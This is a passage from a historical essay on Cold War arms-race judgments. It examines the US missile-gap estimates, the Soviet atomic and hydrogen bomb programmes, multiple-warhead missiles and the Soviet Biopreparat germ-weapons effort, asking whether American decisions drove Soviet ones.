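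Analysts settled on the figure of four later, after studying the whole programme. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reports that SS-6 deployment was limited to four launchers at one complex, and Parkinson and Potter say that nobody firmly identified Plesetsk as an SS-6 base until a satellite mission in 1962. So Ellsberg is right about the Soviet force but wrong about what the estimate said. He was writing more than half a century afterwards, and may have combined what he read in 1961 with what he learned later.

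The discrepancy only slightly weakens Ellsberg's argument, because the Soviets still could not have disarmed the United States with 25 missiles, and the agencies called the force only a "limited threat" to American nuclear forces in their estimate. But it does matter for judging what officials could have known. Even with satellite photographs, the agencies could not rule out a force six times its real size. At the top of their range, America's advantage would have been less than two to one, rather than Ellsberg's ten to one. The Air Force continued to believe that the Soviets had about 50 missiles.

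The new photographs were excellent for forecasting, at least over short periods. A missile base took well over a year to build and was hard to hide from above, so the number of construction sites in 1961 was a fair guide to the number of launchers in 1963. The agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the Soviets had 91.

### After the gap closed

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, called the Soviets' bluff in a speech. He said that even after a surprise Soviet attack, the United States would have at least as much nuclear force left as the Soviets could have used in the attack. Khrushchev had been pressing the West to leave Berlin, partly by claiming superiority. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke, so it was hardly a reply.

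The United States kept building missiles. It had about 40 intercontinental missiles when Gilpatric spoke, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 of one type, the Minuteman. The correction may still have kept the total down. Bird and Bird say it gave the government a basis for a more rational defence programme in 1962 and 1963. According to Gresham, in Warfare History Network, the general in charge of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber and missile force, had pressed for ten times as many missiles as the country eventually built.

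Officials had an honest reason to keep going, as well as institutional ones. According to the September estimate, the Soviets still wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or more a year from 1963. Although the claim that the Soviets were ahead had collapsed, officials still had reason to expect a Soviet buildup. At Los Alamos in 1944, by contrast, the feared rival was about to be defeated. But a forecast of several hundred Soviet missiles does not explain 1,000 American ones, particularly when McNamara was telling Kennedy to double the estimated requirement.

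Alsop defended the larger programme as insurance. By his account, about 30 percent of the relevant intelligence officers still feared a gap in October 1960, and he compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. He asked what chance of national destruction a government could rightly accept to save money, and he thought Eisenhower was "wickedly wrong" to take the risk, even though there turned out to be no gap.

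The question is a good one, but the 30 percent is the share of analysts who held an opinion, not the probability that the country would be destroyed. That would have happened only if those analysts were right and the Soviets attacked. Alsop's argument also works better for some kinds of insurance than for others. If the danger was that a few missiles could destroy the bombers on the ground, the government could disperse the bombers, keep some in the air or put missiles in submarines. These measures made the country safer whether or not the Soviets were racing. A larger American force in fixed silos would also absorb an attack, but a Soviet planner would see it as preparation for an American attack.

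Garthoff identifies the same weakness in the estimates. Drafters leaned towards the worst case because they thought an overestimate would, at worst, lead to too much insurance. With rare exceptions, they treated Soviet plans as fixed and did not consider whether they might depend on what the United States did. The documents therefore contain a great deal about whether the Soviet missiles existed and when they would arrive, but almost nothing about whether the Soviets would have built them anyway.

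### Did the scare bring missiles forward by five years?

Belfield has suggested that the missile scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of intercontinental missiles by about five years, on the grounds that the Soviets began their own build-up about five years later. This estimate conflates the invention of the missile with the size of the force.

Five years is too long for the invention. The Soviets tested their missile before the scare began. Eisenhower had given the American programme top priority in September 1955, partly because of an earlier fear of Soviet missiles, and the first full-range American test came in November 1958. A panic that started in late 1957 cannot have advanced that test by more than a few months. The Soviets would not have waited either. According to the September 1961 estimate, they had begun urgent work on a second missile in about 1958, before the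 United States had deployed any. They had 38 launchers in place by mid-1962.

The claim is more plausible for large stockpiles. Minuteman won approval only in early 1958, after Sputnik, and without the scare Congress might well have funded it more slowly. Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965 and climbed steeply only afterwards. If the United States had matched Soviet deployment, it could have put off building a force of many hundreds until about then. This assumes that the Soviets would have begun their later build-up at the same time even without an American one to catch up with. If they would have begun later, the delay could have been much longer than five years.

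### Forecasts that were too low

The forecasts that Wohlstetter collected from the defence secretary's annual statements erred the other way, underestimating Soviet deployments. McNamara and one other defence secretary made these 51 forecasts between 1962 and 1971, covering intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and two classes of bomber. In 42 cases, the Soviets deployed more than the top of the forecast range. For intercontinental missiles, the middle of the range averaged two-thirds of the actual number.

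Even that figure understates the forecasters' error, because many of the missiles they predicted were already in silos or under construction. Wohlstetter therefore also compared the increase they expected with the increase that followed. The number of intercontinental missiles grew three times as much as the middle forecast, and the number of submarine missiles about twice as much. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. They went from 340 launchers to 720 in the year to October 1967, and he expected them to slow down.

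The CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development* supports Wohlstetter. It says that the projections of the 1960s did not account for the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make "to match or exceed US guided missile deployments".

Wohlstetter blamed the later underestimates of Soviet missile forces on mirror imaging and on embarrassment over the missile gap, which had been an overestimate. Each time Soviet construction paused, perhaps sometimes because of the winter, somebody announced that the build-up was tapering off.

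Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone replied in the same issue as Wohlstetter's second article. They accused him of attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst thought the United States "invariably" overestimated the Soviets. They suspected that his unattributed quotation about who set the pace of the arms race came from York's *Race to Oblivion*, where the sentence is very similar but lacks that word. They had two more substantial objections:

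1. *Numbers are only part of a threat.* The government had expected Soviet missiles to become accurate, and to carry several warheads each, sooner than they did. It had also overestimated Soviet missile defences. Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, recalled forecasts of some 2,000 long-range interceptors and at least 6,000 short-range ones, when the Soviets deployed fewer than 100 of the first kind and none of the second. That mistake helped to justify putting multiple warheads on American missiles.
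2. *Secret estimates are different from the threat that the public hears about.* Officials can release frightening details selectively, and so win support for a large programme even when the classified forecast is modest.

The first of these limits Wohlstetter's finding without refuting it. He had shown that the secretaries underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would have, and Halperin and Stone did not dispute his count. Overestimates of quality continued into the next decade. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008) summarises research that found the United States "seriously overestimated" what the Soviet missile force of the 1970s could do.

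Caution is also warranted because the 51 forecasts are not independent tests. Officials were predicting the same few build-ups year after year, so one misjudgement, about how many missiles the Soviet leaders ultimately wanted, could account for most of the errors on intercontinental missiles. And the count begins in 1962, just after the two best-known overestimates, although Wohlstetter said openly that the missile gap was an exception.

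Halperin and Stone proposed a sequence that fits both sets of figures. Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a major weapon, then too quick to assume that they could mass-produce it, and then surprised by how long production went on. For example, in June 1961 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 1,450 missiles by mid-1966, but they still had fewer than 400 at that date and did not reach 1,450 until 1971. The forecast was badly misleading about the early 1960s, but a planner who remembered only that mistake would have been unprepared for the end of the decade.

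None of this settles why the Soviets built so many missiles. The phrase "match or exceed" in the CIA history suggests that they were trying to catch up with the United States. If so, the scare of 1957 to 1961 helped to produce the large Soviet force that Americans had imagined. Wohlstetter's suggestion that American restraint tempted the Soviets also fits the figures, since American strategic spending was falling while their force grew. The best-known reply to him came from the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, who did not dispute his figures. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), by Warnke's grandson, recounts that Warnke proposed an experiment in which the United States would suspend many of its new weapons programmes and take further steps only if Moscow froze its own build-up. The Soviet response would have given some evidence of whether they would stop building,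 which missile counts could not show.

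## Weapons the rival did build: the Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and missiles that carried several warheads each. The dispute is over whether it would have built them if the United States had held back. For the two bombs, documents that Russia has released since the early 1990s are more helpful than missile counts because they show when Stalin and his officials made their decisions.

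### From a laboratory to a sprint

Soviet physicists were interested in a bomb before they knew of any foreign project. By 1941 Yakov Zel'dovich and Yuli Khariton had calculated, in a paper they never published, that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes their work. They started from an article by Rudolf Peierls, who also drew on it for the memorandum he wrote with Frisch. The work largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

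In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report that concluded an atomic bomb could be built within a few years. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick because the material seemed too good.

During the war, American journals stopped publishing work that might help the Germans build a bomb. In 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, guessed from this silence that the Americans were working on one, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Quester (2011) points out in *The Last Time We Were at “Global Zero”* that publishing more articles would also have frightened foreign physicists, so the Americans could hardly avoid causing alarm.

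On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. According to Holloway, he had also received reports of German work on a bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, read the British report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than his colleagues had thought, but he still doubted that the country could build one during the war. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) puts his staff in 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support workers. In May 1945 he and Beria asked for another 400 people for his laboratory, which would still have been research on a modest scale.

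Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium.

### What the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence agencies had thought 1953 was the most likely date, and General Groves had predicted 20 years. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces Groves's error to conversations with American industrialists. A DuPont official told Groves that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". Houghton calls the error mirror imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviets would have to build a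 bomb the way the Americans had. Many atomic scientists were closer, estimating four or five years from the end of the war.

The Soviets considered their bomb late, because Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947. They had trouble with their first plutonium reactor and shut it down for a year. Uranium was also a problem, and in August 1945 they did not know where they would get enough. Soviet investigators then found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building an earlier, experimental reactor, the first the Soviets built.

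Klaus Fuchs, the refugee physicist who had reviewed German journals with Peierls, went to Los Alamos in 1944 and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. He also warned them that plutonium tends to fission spontaneously, which they could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Khariton, who became chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to be quick.

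Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. Their enrichment plants first produced highly enriched uranium in 1951, and a uranium bomb is much simpler to design than a plutonium one, so they might have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 even without the plutonium design. This suggests that Fuchs and the other spies saved them two or three years at most. The figure would be higher if intelligence also helped with enrichment, and lower if Soviet designers would have solved the plutonium problem themselves in the meantime.

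Belfield and Ruhl are therefore right that the American project gave the Soviets secrets worth stealing, but the secrets mattered less than Hiroshima did. Stalin had known about the project for years, and shortly before the Potsdam conference in July 1945 his agents reported that a test was imminent. Yet he ordered a crash program only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The comparison isn't perfect, because until May 1945 he was also fighting Germany.

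Stalin had his own reasons to want new weapons. He expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, perhaps after Germany and Japan had recovered, and he also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr's hope that telling Stalin about the bomb early might lead to cooperation, but came to believe that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. A Soviet bomb thus seems to have been inevitable at some date, but not by 1949. Without the American bomb, Kurchatov's laboratory would probably have kept growing slowly into the 1950s.

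Stalin's answer to the request of May 1945 would be the best evidence on this. If he had approved factories and a large search for uranium before Hiroshima, the case that he acted independently would be much stronger. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam recalled in their memoirs that he talked there of speeding up the project. An article in The New York Review of Books gives little weight to a similar story from a Russian historian who attended as a junior official, because the historian's book contains many serious errors.

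### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones, such as nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb has to start the fusion reaction, but the explosion can in principle be made as large as its builders want. American scientists had worked on the theory since 1942. They called the weapon the Super and expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

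After the Soviet test of 1949, Edward Teller and several allies in science, Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for the United States to build the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. They argued that the Russians would succeed sooner or later, and that the United States would become a second-class power if it did not build one too. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, and they met on 29 and 30 October. In their report, which York quotes at length in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they said they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present advised against making one.

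Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. To the objection that the Russians might build it anyway, they replied that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". They added that if the Russians ever used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. The six did not need to deny that the Russians would build the weapon, because they rejected a different step in the argument for racing, the assumption that sole possession of it would be decisive.

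The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted President Truman to say that the weapon was wrong and to invite other countries to join "in a solemn pledge" not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a violator's test without inspectors, and would still have its atomic bombs. Their proposal would have provided some evidence about whether the Soviet program was independent of American decisions, since Stalin would have had to accept, refuse or visibly cheat. A Soviet promise would have proved little by itself, because research could continue in secret up to the first test.

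Truman never made the offer. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and about six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. Fuchs had confessed to spying four days before the announcement, and US officials feared that he had given the Soviets the secret of the Super.

If he had, it would have done them little good. In a secret history written in 1952, the physicist Hans Bethe explained that the design Fuchs knew did not work. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, who obtained a partly declassified copy, describe what went wrong:

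- *Ignition.* An atomic bomb was not hot enough to start the reaction in pure deuterium. Adding tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would help, but calculations in 1950 showed that the bomb needed enormous amounts of it. A reactor could make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs, for each kilogram of tritium.
- *Propagation.* Even if part of the deuterium caught fire, it would probably lose heat faster than the reaction produced it, and the rest would not burn.

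Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that scientists could have done these calculations before Truman's decision. The United States had therefore started rushing to build a bomb that would not work, partly because it feared the Soviets had the plans for it.

### Soviet work before Truman's decision

The Soviets did have the plans, as German Goncharov, a designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, later showed from official documents. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, he finds that reports about American research prompted the first Soviet studies in 1945. A small group under Zel'dovich began theoretical work the following year. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the Super, which Soviet leaders took as a sign that the Americans might be making great progress. That June they ordered a second group, which included the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov, to check the theory.

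Within a few months Sakharov had thought of a different, workable bomb, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which he called the Layer Cake. The design Fuchs had passed on was unworkable, but his papers had led to Sakharov's recruitment.

The papers also described a way to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a small amount of fusion fuel, which was close to the idea that later made large hydrogen bombs possible. Soviet scientists thought an ordinary shock wave would compress the fuel more simply, and they did not study the radiation scheme. Hirsch and Mathews described Fuchs's secrets as worse than worthless before these documents came out, so they could not have known this. They were nearly right in practice, since the Soviets kept working on their version of the Super until the winter of 1953–54 and then gave it up.

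The dates of the decisions matter most in Goncharov's account. The stated aim of the 1948 orders was to test the data on whether a superbomb was feasible, not to build one. In June 1949 Soviet weapons scientists drew up a research plan and recommendations for organising the work, but Beria made no new decision on them for almost eight months. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that within four days of Truman's announcement, a committee in Moscow was discussing how to advance the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered a Layer Cake with the force of a million tons of TNT, to be completed in 1954.

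Truman's announcement very likely had something to do with this, but it may have affected only the timing. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb just five months earlier and had good reason to finish their work on it before turning to the hydrogen bomb. Their weapons laboratory was also adding theorists to its hydrogen bomb group in December 1949, before Truman's decision. They were clearly developing the ability to build the weapon, but the documents do not show what Beria would have done if Truman had followed Oppenheimer's advice.

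### The tests

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised an alternative to the failed Super design. Radiation from an atomic bomb strongly compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before the fuel burns. The table lists the main tests that followed.

| Date | Country | Test | Explosive force (TNT) | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 million tons | Teller-Ulam design; over 50 tons in weight, so not a usable weapon |
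| November 1952 | United States | King | 500,000 tons | very large atomic bomb, no fusion |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | 400,000 tons | Layer Cake; an aircraft could carry it |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 million tons | Teller-Ulam design, adaptable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | over a million tons | Soviet equivalent of the Teller-Ulam design, dropped from an aircraft |

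A fair measure of the Soviet lag is the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955. People who defend Truman's decision often count from Mike to the Layer Cake instead, which puts the Soviets only about nine months behind. The Layer Cake was a formidable weapon, with 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, as Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. But it was less powerful than King, and its designers could not scale it up to match Mike. The gap between weapons that an aircraft could carry was 20 months.

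The American tests also helped the Soviets. A month after Mike, Beria told his scientists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. In January 1954 Sakharov and Zel'dovich sketched a bomb in which one explosion would compress a second charge, but they planned to use hot gas and had not realized that radiation would work better. By Goncharov's account, reports of the Bravo test then convinced Soviet scientists that somebody had found an effective method, and they concluded by elimination that it had two stages. They worked out the role of radiation in March and April 1954. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* quotes Sakharov's recollection that several people apparently had the idea at the same time.

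Hirsch and Mathews suspected more direct help. The dust from Mike contained isotopes that could have shown a good laboratory that the fuel had been under extreme compression, and Bethe agreed that the three years to the Soviet test were about what one would expect. The Soviet memo of January 1954 makes this less likely, though. Sakharov had thought of compressing the Layer Cake with a second atomic bomb in 1949 but lacked a practical method, and he still had none fourteen months after Mike. The Soviets later said they had bungled their analysis of the fallout. Knowing that the bomb worked seems to have helped them more than the fallout did.

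### Sakharov and York

Sakharov, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, thought that American scientists had treated Teller unfairly. He believed that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and that in both cases they would have avoided the supposed trap and exploited the opportunity.

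York disagreed with Teller about the decision, but his main argument does not require Stalin to have been any more trusting than Sakharov thought. He supposed that the United States renounced the Super in January 1950 and that the Soviets ignored this and carried on. He then worked out what would have happened:

1. The United States keeps improving its atomic bombs and continues research on small fusion reactions. It tests King by November 1952, and probably earlier, because it no longer has to wait for Mike.
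2. The Soviets test the Layer Cake in August 1953, as they really did. American scientists detect it at once and can tell that fusion was involved. The Soviets have now caught up with King but not overtaken it.
3. The shock produces an American sprint, with more public support than the one in 1950. The scientists also have better computers and the results of their fusion research.
4. At the pace of the real programme, the United States would test a Mike in April 1956. York thinks it could be somewhat faster, and puts the test between September 1955 and April 1956.
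5. In the *worst plausible* case, the Soviets test their own superbomb in November 1955, on the real date. The two countries are then within a few months of each other.
6. In the *most probable* case, the Soviets take longer, because there has been no Mike to show them that a much bigger bomb is possible. They test one in 1957 or 1958, after the Americans.

York argued that a few months either way would not have mattered much, since it takes years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons. The United States also had far more atomic bombs. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, puts the 1955 totals at 3,057 American and 200 Soviet, and adds that American bombers had bases close to Soviet territory.

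York also hoped that a delay of a few years might lead to a better outcome. The idea for very large bombs might then have arrived under Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. He put the chance of success at much less than even, but thought it worth a small risk. In the preface to his book on the debate, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he wrote that American policy had driven the technological arms race "at a substantially faster pace than was really necessary" for the country's security.

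Goncharov's documents, which came out two decades after York's article, mostly support York's most probable case. York guessed that American tests spurred the Soviets on, and the events of spring 1954 suggest he was right, although Bravo seems to have mattered more than Mike. His assumption that the Soviets would have tested the Layer Cake in August 1953 regardless now seems to concede too much to his opponents, because the order to build it came only after Truman's announcement. But some Soviet scientists had started looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike, so they might have found one without an American example.

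The American half of York's timeline is less certain. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the programme Truman ordered, and whether that programme saved time. Bethe thought the invention came from "a series of accidents". If so, an American crash programme begun in 1953 might have taken much longer than York assumed, and in York's worst case the Soviets could have been ahead for years. They would still have faced thousands of American atomic bombs, and Wellerstein doubts that even a Soviet monopoly on the largest weapons would have been intolerable.

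Sakharov and York can therefore both be right, because Sakharov was judging what Stalin would have done and York was judging how much harm it would have caused. Sakharov's view of Stalin should be taken seriously, but he was a young physicist who first visited the Soviet weapons laboratory in June 1949 and took no part in the leaders' deliberations. Beria's long delay doesn't suggest that the government was rushing to exploit an American pause, but it also doesn't show that Stalin would have kept a promise.

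The drafts of the order of 26 February 1950 might settle more of this. If Beria had a version ready before 31 January and was only waiting for a convenient date, Sakharov's view would be much stronger. A note from Beria or Stalin citing Truman's announcement as the reason to go ahead would count against it. Even then, historians would have evidence of how the Soviets responded to an American programme, and would still have to infer how they would have responded to a public renunciation.

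### Several warheads on one missile

The third weapon, the missile with multiple warheads, was an American response to Soviet missile defence. An interceptor can usually destroy only one warhead, so a defender needs several interceptors to stop a missile that carries several warheads aimed at separate targets. In the 1960s the Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow. A second Soviet system, across the north-west of the country, was a defence against aircraft, but some American analysts thought it was another missile defence. The Moscow system ended up with 64 interceptors, rather than the thousands that Americans had forecast.

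The United States first tested missiles of this kind in August 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited each country to 200 interceptors, which removed most of the original reason for the extra warheads. The Americans kept installing them, which they could defend as insurance in case the Soviets broke the treaty. Military planners also valued the extra warheads because they allowed the missiles to cover more targets.

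The Soviets tested their own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and had them in service by about 1975, roughly five years after the Americans. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each, so by the end of the decade American officials worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the United States' land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser when the American deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

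On existence, the Americans were right that the Soviets were building a missile defence, but they greatly overestimated it. Independence is harder to judge for the multiple warheads. In the 1970 arms talks, the United States proposed banning their testing and deployment, verified by inspectors. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. Each proposal favoured the side that made it, because the Americans had already tested these missiles and the Soviets had not. The American ban on tests would have left the Soviets permanently behind. The Soviet proposal would have let them catch up in knowledge through testing and, without inspectors, perhaps build the warheads secretly.

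The failure of those talks shows that the Soviets would not stop while they were behind, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would have done before August 1968. Until then, a ban on flight tests would have treated both countries equally, and each could have watched the other's tests from a distance. Evangelista's finding that major Soviet weapons tended to begin as responses to foreign developments suggests that the Soviets might have waited. But by the late 1960s they were already testing a large missile that released three warheads together, and aiming each one separately would have been a natural next step. The first Soviet order to develop separately aimed warheads would help answer the question. If it was issued before the American tests and did not mention American plans, it would be good evidence that the Soviets would have built the weapon anyway.

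## Biopreparat and the belief that America was cheating

The United States gave up germ weapons unilaterally. It did not do so with the hydrogen bomb or multiple warheads, so historians can only guess how the Soviet Union would have responded in those cases. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" (quoted in *Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology). In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile but continued research on defences.

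The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a "massive expansion" of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to a congressional committee. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975.

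People who worked in the programme heard that the United States was secretly doing the same thing. This was false, but Soviet leaders may have believed and acted on it. Alternatively, officials who wanted the programme for other reasons may have used the claim as an excuse.

### An industry under civilian cover

Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the enlarged programme, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the others. Together the four had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. That is about 17 times the peak staff of the American army's wartime programme.

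The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements, so Biopreparat could pass for part of it. In fact it reported to a new directorate of the General Staff, the military's central planning body. Secrecy was even stricter than for nuclear weapons, and very few officials had clearance.

By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 disease agents and ways to spread them. Seven or eight factories were ready to produce thousands of tons within a year if the leadership expected a major war. The expansion was meant to use genetic engineering, but the 1990 stockpiles still contained only unmodified strains. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people.

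Officials justified the programme by pointing to the United States, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. The aircraft that could spread germs could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. He infers that the targets must have been in Europe and China.

### What Moscow heard about America

Soviet suspicion started from the fact that the United States had a large offensive programme until 1969. In August 1967 the Central Committee and the Soviet government issued a secret decree that reviewed the evidence for that programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, whom Zilinskas quotes, could not obtain the decree but found a reference to it in the index to closed files.

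American agencies then made the suspicion harder to give up. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and germ weapons. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), drawing on notes on a talk by Leitenberg, reports that after the Soviets observed an American germ-weapons test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, the Army and FBI used a double agent to persuade them that the test had involved a different germ.

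After Nixon's announcement, the operation continued with a more dangerous message, that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the operation until early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. By then it was too late to correct the impression. As Wellerstein points out, Soviet intelligence would hardly have believed an American statement that the earlier reports were fabrications.

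Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the Americans, as one channel for the false reports. Soviet leaders stepped up their germ-weapons work in January 1973, and Garthoff linked this to the reports, but by Leitenberg's account the deception had ended about eighteen months earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
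| 1928 | A secret Soviet decree starts a germ-weapons programme |
| 1965 | The FBI and US Army begin their deception |
| August 1967 | A Soviet decree calls for preparations to match the American programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces germ weapons; false reports of a secret American programme follow |
| 1970 or early 1971 | A leading Soviet scientist urges the Central Committee to build new germ weapons |
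| Mid-1971 | The American deception ends |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Both countries sign the Biological Weapons Convention |
| January 1973 | Soviet leaders step up the work |
| March 1975 | The convention takes effect |

The false reports therefore arrived while Soviet officials were considering the expansion, and could have influenced them. But other events in the same period could have influenced them too. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Western biologists were making the discoveries that led to genetic engineering.

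The best-documented use of the belief came later. All the scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The briefers told them that the United States was developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to as well. Some of the scientists saw this as a crude appeal to patriotism. The briefings may help to explain why people stayed in the work, but they can't explain why leaders created Biopreparat, because it had no staff to brief before it existed.

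In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American germ-weapons buildings that the government was turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and the building they saw was much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. A longer tour might not have persuaded him either, since an empty laboratory was consistent with the usual Soviet story. In that story, according to Zilinskas, the Americans had closed their government laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies.

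Mirror imaging also played a part. Soviet officials were convinced the Americans must be breaking the treaty because, in Wellerstein's summary, "it's what they'd do." In 1970 an American military journal published an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Zilinskas assumes the article reached the general in charge of Soviet germ weapons, who could easily have taken it as a sign of official American plans.

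Nixon's ban had some gaps. His public statement restricted research to "defensive measures", according to the summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, but the classified decision allowed the study of offensive uses where this was necessary for defence. The CIA also kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of the ban. The exhibits in the Senate Select Committee's *Intelligence Activities*, from its 1975 hearings, include an inventory of what investigators found in a CIA building.

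Wampler (2001), in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, suggests that such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. They cannot have motivated the 1971 decision, because the stock became public four years later. The revelations may have convinced people already in the programme that they had been right about the Americans. But a store that a spy agency had hidden from the president was very different from the national weapons programme that the KGB described.

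The strongest claim for the deception's influence concerns anthrax. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. The Bangor Daily News reports this with more confidence, saying that officials appear to have increased production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the same book, describes a weaker effect, saying the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held.

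### Reasons closer to home

When the Soviet programme began in 1928, neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy, and Leitenberg says no other country had a programme of this kind. France, which was doing secret research, may be an exception, but Zilinskas traces the Soviet decision to Russia's own experience. German gas had killed tens of thousands of Russian soldiers in the First World War, and typhus and other diseases had devastated the country during the civil war. A small army laboratory reported that germ weapons were feasible, and military leaders ordered offensive and defensive work.

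Foreign programmes had more influence on the Soviet programme after 1945. Soviet troops captured scientists from Japan's Unit 731, and Moscow learned of the joint American, British and Canadian work. Theodor Rosebury, a scientist from the American wartime programme, published an article and a book that convinced Soviet leaders of the value of germ weapons. Some former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Rosebury's writings were the main reason for the Soviet build-up of the 1950s.

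By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was producing so little that the military considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat. Many senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. The American programme was still running, so a real rival had not been enough to keep the Soviet one productive.

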